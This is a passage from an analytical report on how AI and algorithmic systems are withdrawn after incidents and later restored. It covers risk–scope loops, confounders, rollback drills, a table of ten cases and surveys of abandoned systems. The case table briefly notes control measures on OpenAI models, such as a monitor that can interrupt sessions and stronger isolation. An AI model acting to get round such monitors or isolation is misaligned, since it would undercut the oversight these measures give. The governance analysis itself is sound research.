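For a real withdrawal, one can draw a graph with estimated risk on the horizontal axis and scope on the vertical axis, then mark a point for each date and join the points in order. If scope depends only on present risk, the outward and return paths coincide. If not, they enclose a loop. With invented figures, a full cycle might look like this:

| Estimated risk | Scope while risk rises | Scope while risk falls | Gap in percentage points |
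|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 80% | 20 |
| 2 | 100% | 40% | 60 |
| 3 | 60% | 10% | 50 |
| 4 | 20% | 10% | 10 |
| 5 | 10% | 10% | 0 |

The vertical gap in the graph at a risk of 2 shows that the system has 60 points less scope when risk is falling than when it is rising. The horizontal gap shows that the company cut scope to 60 per cent at a risk of 3 but restored that level only when risk fell to about 1.5. Dividing the loop's area by the range of risk gives the average vertical gap, here about 33 points.

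The two patterns from the opening section, "fast out, slow back" and "easy in, hard to withdraw", both produce a loop in which scope is lower on the return path than on the outward path at the same risk. Telling them apart requires a reference line on the graph, showing the scope the company would give a system with that risk and no history. If the outward path follows the line and the return path runs below it, the incident has made the company more cautious. If the return path follows the line and the outward path runs above it, the company was slow to cut a system it had come to depend on.

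Delays in testing and reconnecting can also make scope return by a different path. To tell delay from hysteresis, companies would have to keep recording scope after the risk has stopped changing and see whether the gap between the two paths closes. They would also have to estimate risk by the same method throughout, and make each estimate before deciding on scope. Otherwise they could choose the scope they wanted and adjust the estimate to fit.

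### Why real cases are hard to read

The system that returns after an incident often differs from the original. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) describes a sepsis prediction model from the company Epic that several hundred American hospitals had used. After investigations revealed flaws, Epic released a second version with completely different inputs and a different target to predict. If a hospital used the new version more or less widely than the old one, the redesign alone could explain the difference. Running both versions on the same tests would show how much of the change in risk comes from the redesign.

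Rules and competitors also change while a system is withdrawn. Comparing the system with a similar one that had no incident can remove part of the effect of these changes. If the withdrawn system returns with 70 per cent of its former scope, but a new law has reduced the comparison system to 85 per cent, only 15 of the 30 lost percentage points can be attributed to the incident. However, a serious incident can lead a government or a company to restrict the comparison system too, in which case this method underestimates the incident's effect.

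The hardest confounder is the risk estimate itself. When an incident justifies a higher estimate, the point on the graph moves to the right. But a company under public pressure may raise its estimate more than the evidence warrants. Its extra caution then doesn't show on the graph, because scope looks normal for the stated risk. One remedy is to give two groups of outside experts the same technical findings but tell only one group about the publicity. Any difference between their estimates would measure the effect of the publicity.

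### Better evidence from planned tests

In a rollback drill, a company moves some customers to an older version or a substitute, then moves them back. It can time each step and count how many tasks still work. Because nothing has gone wrong, the estimated risk stays the same, so if some use doesn't return afterwards, the cause must be switching costs and habits. The drill doesn't involve the investigators, lawyers and officials who can slow a real return, and the company learns little from a short drill about losing a system for a month.

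When a company is ready to restore access, it could also choose at random which customers get it back first. Suppose one group returns after two weeks and another after eight. If the second group then uses the system less, the extra six weeks caused the difference, because chance decided who waited. The company can also compare false positives, complaints and other common events between the groups. It cannot measure rare disasters this way, for the same reason that it cannot measure them with a small first release. The comparison also fails if members of one group can reach the system through the other. Making customers wait longer for the sake of the experiment would be unfair if they depend on the service, as a hospital might. A company that has to stagger the return anyway, because of limited computing power, could randomise the order with little extra effort.

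If companies registered their resumption criteria before release, an observer could see whether a system returned under the original standard or a stricter one, and when each amendment was made. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems before and during use, shows what such a register might contain. By default, a harmful event that contradicts an important safety claim stops the system until a review, while repeated near misses lead to repairs. If reviewers have more warnings than they can handle, the case goes to a higher level, because unread warnings do not count as monitoring.

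Each failure then passes through six stages: discover, reproduce, contain, fix, verify and learn. A stage cannot be recorded until its conditions are met, and where the consequences are serious, the team that made a repair cannot also verify it. Dated entries for these stages would supply most of the times described above. R-BED also requires at least one part of the evaluation to change after every failure. A system under this framework can therefore never return on exactly the same evidence used to admit it the first time, and an observer would have to judge whether the new test addresses the fault that occurred.

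### The main cases side by side

The table covers ten withdrawals from the earlier sections. For pauses in training, "days in use" means days since the previous restart. An empty cell means the accounts of the case do not give the figure.

| Case | Days in use before the cut | Days withdrawn | Who decided | What changed on return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | about 120 | about 28 | Data protection authority; OpenAI blocked access | Privacy notice, objection form, age question |
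| Cruise's driverless taxis in California, 2023 | | no return | State regulator; later General Motors | |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | 4 | no return | OpenAI | Earlier version took its place |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | | at most 7 | OpenAI | Paying subscribers only |
| Grok in Malaysia, 2026 | | 12 | Communications regulator | Limits on editing photographs of real people |
| Grok in Indonesia, 2026 | | 22 | Communications ministry | The same limits, and a warning of a new block |
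| OpenAI's long-running internal model, 2026 | | | OpenAI | Monitor that can interrupt a session |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 3 | 19 | US Department of Commerce | Stricter classifier, obligations to the government |
| Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's coming models, August 2026 | | 14 | OpenAI | Stronger isolation, rule to pause in case of doubt |
| Training of OpenAI's most capable models, September 2026 | 23 | 11 | OpenAI | No internet access |

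All eight systems or activities that returned did so with a new condition or less scope. Even if these eight were a random sample, the share of all returns that fit this pattern could be as low as 69 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The sample is far from random, since OpenAI accounts for five of the eight and the two Grok cases share one incident. Journalists and companies also have little reason to describe a system that was withdrawn for a day and returned unchanged, so such cases are probably missing.

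Among systems that returned, the seven known absences lasted about four weeks at most. Systems that stay away for years cannot appear in the "returned" group until they come back, so these figures do not show that most withdrawals are short. A fair estimate would follow every system from the day it was withdrawn and count absences that have not ended as unfinished. The table is useful mainly for its counterexamples. For instance, a government can withdraw a popular model within days, as happened with Fable 5, and a temporary suspension can become permanent without another order, as happened with Cruise.

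### Studies of abandoned systems

Larger collections exist, but their compilers studied why organisations stop using algorithms and rarely recorded whether the algorithms returned. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identifies 61 automated systems that public bodies in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had paused or cancelled. The team asked experts for examples, searched public documents and news reports, and studied 12 cases in depth, with 23 interviews.

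Of the 61 systems, 31 were already in use when the public body stopped them, 9 had reached a pilot and 3 were in development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition, that the researchers classed as pre-emptive. Doubts about whether the system worked contributed to 31 decisions, protest or criticism from civil society to 26, critical media investigations to 24 and legal action to 19. Several factors often applied to the same case.

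Some of these systems lasted much longer than the AI models in the table. The Los Angeles police used the crime-prediction software PredPol from 2009 to 2020, and Michigan used an automated system to detect unemployment fraud from 2013 to 2015. But the researchers had no list of systems that stayed in use, so they could not calculate how likely a public body is to withdraw a system, or tell whether long use makes withdrawal less likely. They also counted pauses and cancellations together.

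Johnson and colleagues did include systems that survived. Of the 40 campaigns against algorithms they examined, 24 had led at least one organisation to abandon the system. They drew cases from three incident databases, published research and conversations with experts, and favoured those with enough documentation to build a timeline. The 60 per cent success rate therefore reflects how they selected cases and is a poor guide to campaigns in general.

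One paper divides the abandonment of an algorithmic system into six phases, which can repeat or overlap: discovery of the system or its harm, diagnosis, dissemination of the criticism, dialogue with the owner, a decision, and the system's "death". Some owners abandoned their systems within hours of the discovery, while cases that depended on courts took years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's care benefits, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than 40,000 dollars on experts before winning a settlement.

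Consumer products were withdrawn faster than systems that organisations use on people who may not know about them. Stand-alone chatbots were also easier to abandon than algorithms on which other procedures depended, which fits the pattern "easy in, hard to withdraw". The comparison is qualitative, though, and the embedded systems may also have lasted longer because they were less visible to the public or more useful to their owners.

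Johnson and colleagues counted a system as abandoned even if only one of its users had dropped it. One example is PredPol, whose maker renamed itself Geolitica a month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the system. Another company later bought the technology. PredPol's scope had shrunk in one city while the product continued elsewhere, so researchers studying returns have to decide whether to follow a product or its use in one place.

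More recently, Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, searched the response field of 2,109 entries in the AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies, for words such as "suspension" and "withdrawal". They found 143 matches and kept 91 as real cases of abandonment, of which 77 occurred after deployment. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91. The paper's text and summary table give different counts for several other factors, but the leading ones are in the same order in both.

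The 52 discarded entries are more interesting for the study of reinstatement. Some did not involve an AI system, and others involved one that its owner had updated or brought back. The paper's examples of such "resurrection" include the recruitment company HireVue, which removed facial analysis from its screening software but kept the rest, and Uber, which suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but resumed in Pittsburgh. The paper does not report how many of the 52 were returns, so its database search cannot provide a rate of reinstatement.

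Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, worked on a larger scale, collecting 9,705 news articles from three databases and using a language model to extract and classify the responses to each incident. Their scheme adds categories for restricting a system's features and for limiting its use, but has none for restoring either. They checked 300 classifications by hand. Several articles can cover the same incident, so the articles are not independent incidents.

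Even if a database had a field for restoration, it would often be empty. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and found that only 48 had a report tagged as a response. Of the 163 tagged reports, just 5 were unprompted official statements from a developer or user of the system. These expressed an intention to learn but did not explain what would change. The database relies heavily on English-language news, so companies may have published more elsewhere.

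A modest next step would be to review the 52 entries that Chappidi and Singh set aside, identify the systems that came back, and look up the date and terms of each return. This sample would still overrepresent incidents that made the news, but it would include many more developers than the ten cases above.
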